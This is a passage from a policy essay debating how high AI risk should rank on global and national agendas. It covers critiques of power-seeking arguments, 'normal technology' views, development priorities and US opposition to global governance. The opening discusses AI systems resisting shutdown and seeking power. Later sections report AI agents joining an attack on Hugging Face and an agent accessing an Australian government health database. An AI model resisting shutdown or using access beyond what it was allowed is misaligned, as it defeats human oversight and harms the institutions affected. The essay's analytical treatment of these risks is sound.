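Thorstad answers that resisting shutdown is different from trying to rule. The theorem helps explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already determined to take over, but it doesn't show that any system would want to. Power in Turner's sense is also useful to kind agents, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would want to be well placed to save them.

He then replaces the model's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, so engineers could make AI safe by building one. Alternatively, a clever agent would see that a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth about as much as being switched off. But then the number of states predicts very little, and that number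 was the only basis for expecting agents to resist shutdown.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is to the shuffling itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle swaps the two numbers, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, far more shuffles favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Developers train systems, imperfectly, towards particular values instead of choosing them at random. The share of imaginable agents that would resist shutdown is therefore weak evidence of what the agents that companies build would do.

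### What survives the critique

The objections to the theorem are strong, but Thorstad's treatment of the informal argument is weaker. He offers a chatbot's well-behaved answer as evidence about its goals, even though he grants that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. A system can also know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Current models can explain why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, yet OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack was nothing like a bid for world power, but it suggests that moral knowledge does not reliably restrain a system.

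Thorstad also asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek power, while Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will. Very few army officers ever attempt a coup, but coups still happen. Similarly, if companies run millions of AI agents, a small faulty fraction might do enormous harm, though the other agents might help people stop it.

The case also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad claims to show, at the least, that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, which is different from showing that the conclusion is false. Governments build flood defences without proof that a flood is coming, but hydrologists can estimate the chance of one from records of past floods. Nobody has such a record for AI takeovers, so a risk that is "unproved" could have a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

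Thorstad says that the attention governments have given to existential risk from AI, such as Britain's 2023 summit, needs an equally strong argument to support it. He adds that doubts about speculative threats may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

How far AI should fall down the agenda depends on how much of the danger comes from power-seeking systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 per cent, with 3 points from loss of control and 2 from terrorists and dictators who misuse AI. If Thorstad persuaded it to divide the loss-of-control figure by ten, the total would fall to 2.3 per cent. AI might then lose first place, but it would hardly rank level with road safety. Catastrophic misuse, extreme concentration of power and mass unemployment could all happen without power-seeking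 AI, so a critic who wants AI ranked low needs separate arguments against each of them.

### How much a rescue is worth

In an earlier paper, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad questioned the enormous value that writers such as Bostrom place on preventing extinction. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk by 10^−8 saves a hundred million lives, but he assumes that humanity will go on to survive for a billion years. Humanity probably won't last that long if the risk is high this century and stays high in later ones.

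Let r be the chance of extinction in each century and v the value of a century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises the total to v / r. The gain is v, the value of one century, however large r is. If r is 20 per cent, humanity can expect four more centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to five. On Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century, his tiny cut in risk would save 50 lives instead of a hundred million. A higher estimate of the risk, if it applies to every century, therefore makes the future we would be protecting shorter and less valuable.

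The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous time and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk drops to one in a million per century once the AI transition is over, humanity can expect about a million more centuries, and Bostrom's cut in risk is again worth roughly ten million lives. People who want to put AI first often believe something like this, because they expect well-managed AI to help with other dangers. But it is an extra premise about the very distant future, and it has little evidence to support it.

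A government that cares mainly about its living citizens can ignore this dispute, since it never gave weight to later centuries. The calculation lowers the value of preventing extinction from any cause, so it gives no reason to put nuclear war or engineered plagues ahead of AI. It does strengthen the case for putting poverty and health ahead of AI, but only for people who had put AI first for the sake of the distant future.

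### Change at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) classes AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

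In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's spread through society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and then workplaces and laws slowly adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in research does not bring equally sudden change to workplaces and laws. In a guide to the essay, published on their newsletter of the same name, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives governments many points at which to step in.

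The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI progress, quotes much of the evidence from *AI as Normal Technology* in its rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The software company Epic's sepsis detector did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safe at each stage of road testing before expanding it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

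The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, rather than the most careful ones. Its concern is with AI companies, governments and armed forces. No regulator makes an AI company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, and a hospital's caution does not slow that loop. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the loop would lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems and that better technical design cannot remove them. Yet they concede in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems automate the research that makes them better.

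The two camps disagree even about how widely AI is used now. The guide cites a survey in which about 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, while the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The two figures almost certainly measure different behaviour or different groups of doctors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence on the speed of adoption mixed, and mentions that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Both sides would therefore expect a lag of a few years.

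Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption would generally remain slow wherever mistakes have severe consequences now looks more doubtful. *Load-Bearing*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can guard against the risks. If the paper is right, competition can overcome caution even where failure is dangerous.

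Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they consider the *median* outcome, and they don't try to assign probabilities to the others. A minister could agree that the transition will most likely take decades and still worry about a one-in-ten chance that it happens much faster. They answer that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That is a real drawback, but how much weight it deserves depends on the probabilities they leave out.

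### Attackers don't have to wait

Slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). A criminal with a laptop can use AI without the years of reorganisation that a company needs. Kapoor and Narayanan base their confidence that misuse can be managed on a separate argument, that defenders can use the same tools as attackers and that societies can become more resilient.

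Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary controls on what companies may release. They compare such controls with nuclear non-proliferation, which could work, at enormous expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, because rivals match the leading models within months and anyone can download "open-weight" models and run them privately. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would therefore have to keep expanding restrictions until they were licensing models and controlling what researchers could publish. The US government once put export controls on encryption software in the name of fighting crime, but it later gave them up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

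Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

| Danger | What Kapoor and Narayanan propose |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI-assisted test attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, to find their weak points first; rewards for people who report flaws |
| Biological attacks | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products; tracking of dangerous materials; trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI |
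| Both | Money from legislatures, early warning systems, and agencies that pass information on quickly |

The record in cybersecurity partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and because the tools were freely available, defenders learned to use them well. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites for a period in the early internet. A comparable period with engineered viruses could kill millions of people before the defences caught up. Screening DNA orders is also a restriction at a bottleneck, much like the controls they dislike, though it applies further from the AI companies.

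Most of the work of building resilience would fall to national ministries, utilities and hospitals rather than heads of government. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect it because it requires many bodies to cooperate and legislatures to fund it, whereas an executive can restrict a few companies by itself. Some of the work needs diplomacy, because a buyer rejected by a careful DNA supplier can try a careless one abroad. But governments could agree on common screening rules without putting AI at the centre of the global agenda.

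Other organisations have taken up the proposal. RAND (2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of public policy on AI, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* The same article reports that more than 50 experts could not entirely agree on what the term covers. Until governments commit to specific measures, such as a deadline for every hospital to test its backups, they can claim to be pursuing resilience while doing very little.

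### The revision of November 2026

By late 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were asking for more than they had before. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL and wrote that adapting to advanced AI will need "dramatic institutional change and broad societal resilience".

Kapoor and colleagues chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects. In one corner are people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including many heads of AI companies and, less obviously, some of the industry's fiercest critics. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in a third corner, with people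 who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

In Kapoor and colleagues' medical example, an enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a sceptic points out that clinical trials take years. They accept the sceptic's point and then ask whether governments could make trials faster, perhaps by replacing part of them with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on the same kind of delay, so both camps have reason to care whether institutions can shorten it, and health ministers can work on that now.

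The main change from 2025 concerns recursive self-improvement. The original essay barely discussed it, and the guide said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. The new agenda puts measuring progress towards it first. Kapoor and colleagues still think it is some way off. They say AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers but more slowly on open-ended ones, and they report that when they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. But they now want early warning of self-improvement, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Their tone on preparedness has also changed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay calls resilience the most neglected defence and says it must become central.

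Reforming drug approval, legal services, schools and power grids within a decade or two would take more political effort than one treaty among the leading AI powers. That effort would be spread across domestic ministries, and alignment would be only one defence among several. This view counts equally against an emergency process at leaders' level that concentrates on stopping superintelligence and against leaving AI near the bottom of a long list.

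### An early reply: fear the people first

Narayanan's doubts about AI as a *global* priority go back to the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) appeared that same day and argued that it was not. The three wrote that the greatest risks of past technologies had come from people who used them to gather power and wealth. They thought a "rogue human" using AI would be far more likely to do any harm a rogue AI could do, and to do it first. They also distrusted the company heads who had signed the statement, whose proposed rules they thought would strengthen those companies' position.

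They also argued to the signatories that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should close their data centres at once. If that danger was far off, they said, governments should deal with more urgent problems first. But a danger ten years away can still be urgent if the treaty that would prevent it takes ten years to negotiate.

Later events have supported their main point. The 2023 statement left out concentration of power, which by 2026 was a leading worry on the UN's scientific panel. The danger has turned out to involve governments as much as companies. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay gives the example of the US government designating Anthropic, whose head had signed the statement, as a supply chain risk. The fear that signatories would use regulation to entrench themselves remains largely untested, because even in 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan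 could find no concrete federal action on widely supported ideas such as transparency and auditing.

Lazar and colleagues' view of the timing has held up less well. They believed that most signatories thought runaway AI would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. Three years later, Narayanan was helping to set up an organisation to watch for one route to runaway AI. The attack on Hugging Face also counts against them, although a single case can't show whether rogue agents or rogue humans will do more harm.

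The three wanted governments to address AI by starting with inequality, threats to freedom and the harms of existing systems, and to keep extreme risks in the discussion without letting them dominate it. In practice the two agendas overlap. For example, an inspector with access to an AI company's computers could discover an executive's plan to abuse its systems, or a system that the engineers no longer controlled.

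## The case for treating AI within development, climate and other existing agendas

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted governments to start with the harms of AI systems already in use. Many low- and middle-income governments would start with harms that have little to do with AI, such as hunger, debt, power cuts and damage from storms and rising seas. They see AI first as a chance to catch up with richer countries, and they fear that rules made elsewhere will keep them dependent. The main reason for handling AI through the bodies that already work on development and climate is that they know these concerns well.

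### Harms that are already certain

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). That is about two thirds of the 194 statements counted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reports that nearly three quarters of speakers brought up climate change, and the word that stood out over the six days was "peace", according to allAfrica's *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). Mentioning AI also doesn't commit a government to act on it, and many of the 128 asked who designs AI, who benefits and who answers for the harm, so the count doesn't mean that 128 governments want an emergency process.

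*UN General Debate spans global challenges, from climate change to nuclear risks* (Reilly, 2026) samples speeches from countries that rarely make headlines. Ethiopia's president, Taye Atske Selassie, credited the UN with "remarkable victories against extreme poverty" but said they had never been enough. José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste complained that states spend trillions on "perfecting forms of death" when a fraction of the money could go to clean water, food, schools and clinics. Namibia's president, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, asked for reform of the international financial system and welcomed a new African credit rating agency. Ratings affect the interest a government pays on its debts, so fairer ratings would leave more for public services. Small island states warned that rising seas were already redrawing national boundaries (Global Issues, *The Takeaway*, 2026).

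Some of these problems also have remedies with a track record. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, releasing money as programmes meet agreed targets, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). No effort to reduce the risk of losing control of AI has a comparable record.

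The stronger argument for putting development first is that a government such as Timor-Leste's can build clinics but has almost no say over what an AI laboratory in California trains next. The argument that development problems are more certain than AI risks is weaker, because an uncertain harm can still be larger in expectation, and an engineered plague would kill people in Dili as well as in San Francisco.

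### Catching up, and staying dependent

Many of the same governments are enthusiastic about AI and hope to "leapfrog", as some countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building a full landline network. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and that electricity is still arriving after a century. He argued that AI need not take so long. A rural clinic can already get a scan read in minutes, and a smallholder can plant with the same forecasts as a large farm business.

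Forecasts of how much AI will help developing countries differ enormously. In August 2026 the World Bank reported that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly fill gaps in power, connectivity and skills. In July the International Monetary Fund had said that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, under the right circumstances. That is about 0.4 per cent of extra growth a year, whereas a century of growth at 2 per cent a year makes an economy seven times as large. If the Fund is nearer the truth, AI belongs with roads and schools as one useful investment among several, but if the World Bank is, AI is probably the largest development question of all, and poor countries would have their own reasons to want their leaders to deal with it directly.

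Both forecasts depend on conditions that many countries don't meet. Guterres said in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) quotes two opposite reactions to this gap. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said "Our slumber worries me more than AI", while the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu argued that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks ordinary electricity.

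Leaders worry about dependence as much as delay. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or mere recipients of standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned of dependence on foreign "technologies and rules". A safety standard written around the largest American models might, for instance, require tests that a university in Kinshasa couldn't afford, leaving only foreign companies able to sell AI there.

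Two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the charge more harshly in July 2026. Their *Joint statement* (2026) says that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and has consolidated "neocolonial structures". By their figures, a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour. The coalitions want an end to this "extractivism", penalties for corporate abuses, fairer rules on data, and publicly owned computing power.

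The coalitions also ask for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the climate treaties. It gives every country a duty to act, but requires more of the countries that did most to cause the problem and can best afford to fix it. Applied to AI, it would put the heaviest obligations on the United States and China, which people worried about loss of control also want. But the coalitions don't represent governments, and some governments seek the investment that the coalitions distrust. Rwanda, for example, wants to become Africa's AI hub.

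### Speeches and strategies from Africa

Iluobe and Selvan tried to measure how African governments think about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI from ten governments and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They read each document in full and rated it by hand, because the speeches were too few and too varied for software that sorts texts by topic.

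They judged each strategy's tone (enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", treating AI as a tool to manage), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and its detail about who would carry out and monitor the plans. They sorted governments' speeches into three groups. "Development champions" pay little attention to risk, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine strong ambitions for growth with real discussion of risk.

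They also distinguished "proximate" risks from "structural" ones. Proximate risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms. Structural risks grow as AI becomes more capable, and include concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

Every strategy and every government's speeches got the top rating for emphasis on development, except Morocco's speeches, which were rated medium. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. Attention to safety varied much more.

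| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments devote comparatively little attention to AI safety, but half of the strategies they rated scored medium-high or better. Leaders seem to talk about safety less than their officials write about it. Of the nine countries with ratings for both speeches and strategies, four scored lower in speeches and only South Africa scored higher.

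The neglect that Iluobe and Selvan describe is mainly of structural risk. They found almost no sustained discussion of concentrated power, technological dependence or frontier AI. But they published no separate rating for structural risk, so this finding rests on their overall impression. Their division between structural and proximate risks is also debatable. They count "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, both discussed in Kenya's strategy, as proximate concerns, although both look a good deal like concentration of power.

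Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions where AI was the main subject, which is the most serious limit for a dispute about priorities. A minister's speech at an AI conference won't show whether the minister would put AI above or below food prices. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language, and they warn that strategies often promise more than a government can deliver. Their sample covers the African states most engaged with AI, since most countries on the continent have no AI strategy.

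### Is AI safety a luxury good?

Some observers think AI safety is like a luxury good, which in economics means a good that takes a growing share of people's spending as they get richer. On this view, a government with too few nurses and teachers is right to meet basic needs before it addresses uncertain or distant risks. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in the argument but give two replies.

The first reply to this case is that many of the risks have already arrived. Altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. So not all AI safety work can wait. But most of the examples are of immediate risks, which African governments already discuss. They give a health minister in Accra little reason to spend time on the risk of losing control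 of AI. The reply is stronger on dependence, because a government that builds its public services on one foreign supplier will find it hard to leave later.

Iluobe and Selvan's second reply is that the trade-off between safety and growth isn't fixed and is "largely artificial". They argue that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritise, and that optimistic talk about AI makes caution look like obstruction. That may well explain some of the enthusiasm for AI, but it doesn't show that governments' priorities are wrong. Clinics might deserve to come first regardless of lobbying. Iluobe and Selvan also don't estimate what safety measures would cost or how much growth they would protect.

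Their table allows a rough test of whether safety is a luxury. If it is, the richer countries in the sample should pay it more attention. The strategies don't show this pattern, since Ethiopia and Rwanda score medium-high while Egypt, which is considerably richer, scores low. The speeches fit the theory better, because Morocco and South Africa, which gave safety more attention, are richer than Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia. A proper test would rate European and Asian governments the same way, which Iluobe and Selvan did not attempt.

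The companies that build frontier AI would pay most of the cost of managing its risks, so the luxury argument is also wrong to assume that a poor country would have to pay for safety itself. A small state needs only a signature and some of its diplomats' time to support strict rules. In September 2026, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye endorsed a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The endorsers want companies to test models before release and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. A government can evidently put its own country's development first and still want a dedicated international body for AI.

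### AI inside other agendas

India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the global South. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the resulting declaration, which has seven principles, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. Six concern skills, wider access, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. The seventh concerns trustworthy systems, for which the endorsers relied on voluntary industry measures and the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. At Bletchley Park in 2023, by contrast, governments including the United States, China and India agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI.

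The Delhi summit was still a meeting about AI, so it wasn't mainstreaming in the strict sense, but development goals had taken over most of the programme. As with the American programme for the G20, a meeting on AI did not necessarily focus on its gravest dangers.

At the same summit, Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). The $3 billion target is small beside the more than $250 billion of investment in AI infrastructure that the summit attracted. Under the plan the United Nations published in 2025, between $1 billion and $3 billion would take a group of countries from almost no AI capacity to early projects in health, education and farming within two to four years. The case for need is strong, since 84 per cent of the least developed countries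 had no national AI strategy in 2024.

The money would come from voluntary contributions, perhaps including donations by technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Under another option in the plan, creditors would cancel a country's debts if it spent the same amount on AI. A government that owed $100 million would have to put $100 million into AI instead, leaving nothing extra for food or clinics, so the swap would help only if AI was a good use of the money anyway.

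The plan borrows methods from the global funds for vaccines and for AIDS, but it also shows the problems with adding AI to existing agendas. UN advisers had concluded in 2024 that the organisation's existing funds lacked expertise in AI and could not always pay governments directly, so the plan proposed a new one. The United Nations warned that new AI funds might duplicate one another's work and compete. With aid budgets falling, they might also compete with health programmes. In July 2026 Guterres had still not sent the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. If the fund opens, it could train regulators who could then follow negotiations on frontier AI, but it would not make any frontier model safer.

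The UN climate talks took up AI at COP31 in November 2026. Türkiye, the host, launched a voluntary Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge to reduce AI's environmental footprint and use AI for green development, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31*. A Turkish minister announced 80 endorsements without saying how many came from countries and how many from companies. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, told the meeting that people should not have to accept higher bills and more pollution now in return for promises about the future.

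Climate negotiators are well placed to deal with the electricity demand of data centres, which Guterres has warned could exceed that of all but five countries by 2030. But if an AI model might help someone design a pathogen, a climate conference can address only the electricity the model uses.

### Three threats and one story about power

Guterres has tried to link AI to the older agendas while still ranking it high. On 16 September 2026 he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", and he spent nearly half of his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). The following week he told the General Assembly that AI and climate change were "chapters of the same story, the story of power". He added war and peace to make a list of "four great tests of power", according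 to The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He described power passing from governments to a few companies and individuals, and from people to machines.

This account gives Belize a reason to care about frontier AI. A government that would skip a meeting on misaligned systems might well attend one on who controls AI and who profits from it. The account also fits the risk of extreme concentration of power very closely.

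It fits loss of control less well. A laboratory in a perfectly equal society could still build a system that its engineers couldn't switch off. Guterres also uses "existential" loosely. Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'*, describes inequality as a force that multiplies the other two threats, which seems more accurate. Inequality ruins and shortens many lives, but it seems unlikely to end humanity's prospects on its own.

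A government also cannot use the list to decide what to do when its items compete. At the September briefing, Guterres also said that de-escalation in the Middle East must be "priority one, priority two and priority three". His order of priorities within AI has also varied by occasion. In Geneva in July, he put safety first and capacity in developing countries third. Later that month in Shanghai, he put capacity first and safety standards second.

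Linking AI to climate change also has a political drawback. In his own speech to the Assembly, Donald Trump said the people who had predicted death from global warming were now predicting it from AI, and he dismissed both predictions. A government that rejects climate policy can more easily reject AI policy if the UN presents them as one cause. Guterres's framing probably gains support among the Assembly's many developing countries, but it may lose some in the United States, whose cooperation matters most because many of the leading AI companies are American.

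### Who would be responsible

Critics of treating AI within existing agendas object that when many bodies share responsibility for a risk, none is accountable for it. The UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. No development bank, climate conference or health agency is responsible for preventing such harm.

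A case from September 2026 shows the difficulty of dividing AI among existing bodies. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. A health body could ask whether patients' privacy had suffered, and a telecommunications body could examine network security. Neither would have a mandate to ask why the company had failed to control its agent, or whether the next one might do something worse. Even the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers only civilian AI, though Guterres pointed out that the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield.

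Those who want AI handled within existing agendas reply that the few states that build AI would control a single global process. Iluobe and Selvan report that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. They also cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African languages and conditions. Rival centres of power are forming too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China is building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing have made a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents.

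These are good reasons to worry about who would run a central process, but spreading AI over many bodies doesn't give Belize or the Congo more control while American and Chinese companies go on making the main decisions. It may even hurt small states most, because a mission with a handful of diplomats can follow one negotiation on AI much more easily than six. A vote would protect them, and a process that gave every UN member one would answer much of the objection, if the states that build AI agreed to take part.

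The call by Finland and Norway could be the basis for a bargain. Its endorsers want verification, reports of serious incidents, and access for countries in every region to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Developing countries would get some of the help they seek through the capacity fund, and in return they would support rules on frontier AI in large numbers. For Kenya or South Africa, that might be worth more than a pledge at a climate conference, provided the money for capacity arrived before the rules took effect.

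## The case for leaving AI to national governments and small groups of states

A bargain like that would need the United States. In September 2026 its president and his science adviser both told the UN that they would accept no global control of AI. People who agree with them believe that the warnings exaggerate the danger, or that bodies in which every country has a seat would handle AI badly even if the warnings are right, or both. If the first belief is correct, AI should be lower on everyone's agenda. The second affects only who should deal with AI, so a person could think it the gravest danger in the world and still want to keep it out of the General Assembly.

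### What the United States told the UN

Trump's speech to the General Assembly on 22 September mixed the two beliefs. He mocked the warnings, but in the passage reprinted in RedState's *Trump* (2026) he also said "we have to be careful". He said the Justice Department had already acted on the subject and that law enforcement would "rein things in" if necessary, but moments later he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He also renamed it "super intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. American officials now use that name for AI in general, whereas researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

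Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, spoke in the Security Council the next day and relied more on the second belief. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". Hürriyet Daily News reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices.

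National governments still have work to do. In MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios says that Washington has worked with frontier AI companies on testing new abilities, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses.

His main argument was democratic. Americans' elected representatives would make the rules for Americans, he said, and other governments should do the same for their own people. Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad rule, but not an international regulator. This argument is strong for rules whose effects stay at home, such as whether schools may use chatbots, but much weaker when the harm crosses a border. Australians can't vote in American elections, and their government says it heard about the OpenAI agent in its health database only months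 later, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Congress could require American companies to warn foreign governments promptly, but it would be acting for people who can't vote for its members.

Supporters can add that nobody yet understands the technology well enough to regulate it worldwide. For example, a treaty might cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers might then match those models with far less. Amending a treaty takes years. If countries write their own rules, they can copy the ones that work, whereas a mistake in a global rule would affect every country.

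Ignorance can also be a reason for caution. In September 2025 the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky told the Council that AI was "not yet fully known or controllable" and concluded that a race to develop it might endanger humanity, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. Ignorance about AI is a good reason to oppose detailed global rules on how to build it, but a poor reason to oppose a global duty to report accidents, since the reports would reduce the ignorance.

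The last reason is that controls could delay AI's benefits. Trump said he would not "stifle growth" of something that many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Suppose new medicines would save 100,000 lives a year and controls delayed them by two years, leading to 200,000 deaths. If the controls also cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a hundred million people by one percentage point, they would save a million lives in expectation, far more than the delay would lose. A cut of a tenth of a point would save only 100,000, and the controls would do more harm than good. So this argument depends on how large the risk is, and therefore on the first belief. It also applies as much to national controls as to global ones.

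Some Americans who want faster AI development argue that losing the race to China would be an existential threat to their country's position as a superpower, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. They are using a national security argument to support fewer restrictions. A government persuaded by it might put AI at the top of its agenda and still do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

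### Why a small group might do better

In 2009 the writer Moisés Naím popularised international relations scholars' general argument for small groups under the name "minilateralism". He proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that can make the largest difference to a problem. For frontier AI that number is low, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the leading models. A rule that those two governments enforced would reach most of the developers, even if none of the other 191 UN members adopted it.

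Fewer parties can also agree faster. Two governments have one bilateral relationship between them, seven have 21, and the 193 UN members have 18,528. If each government had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing a text, two would both accept it 98 per cent of the time, but all 193 would accept it only 14 per cent of the time. The true gap is smaller, because governments follow one another's lead and the General Assembly can vote when consensus fails. Limiting talks to two governments also helps little if one of them is the government most likely to refuse.

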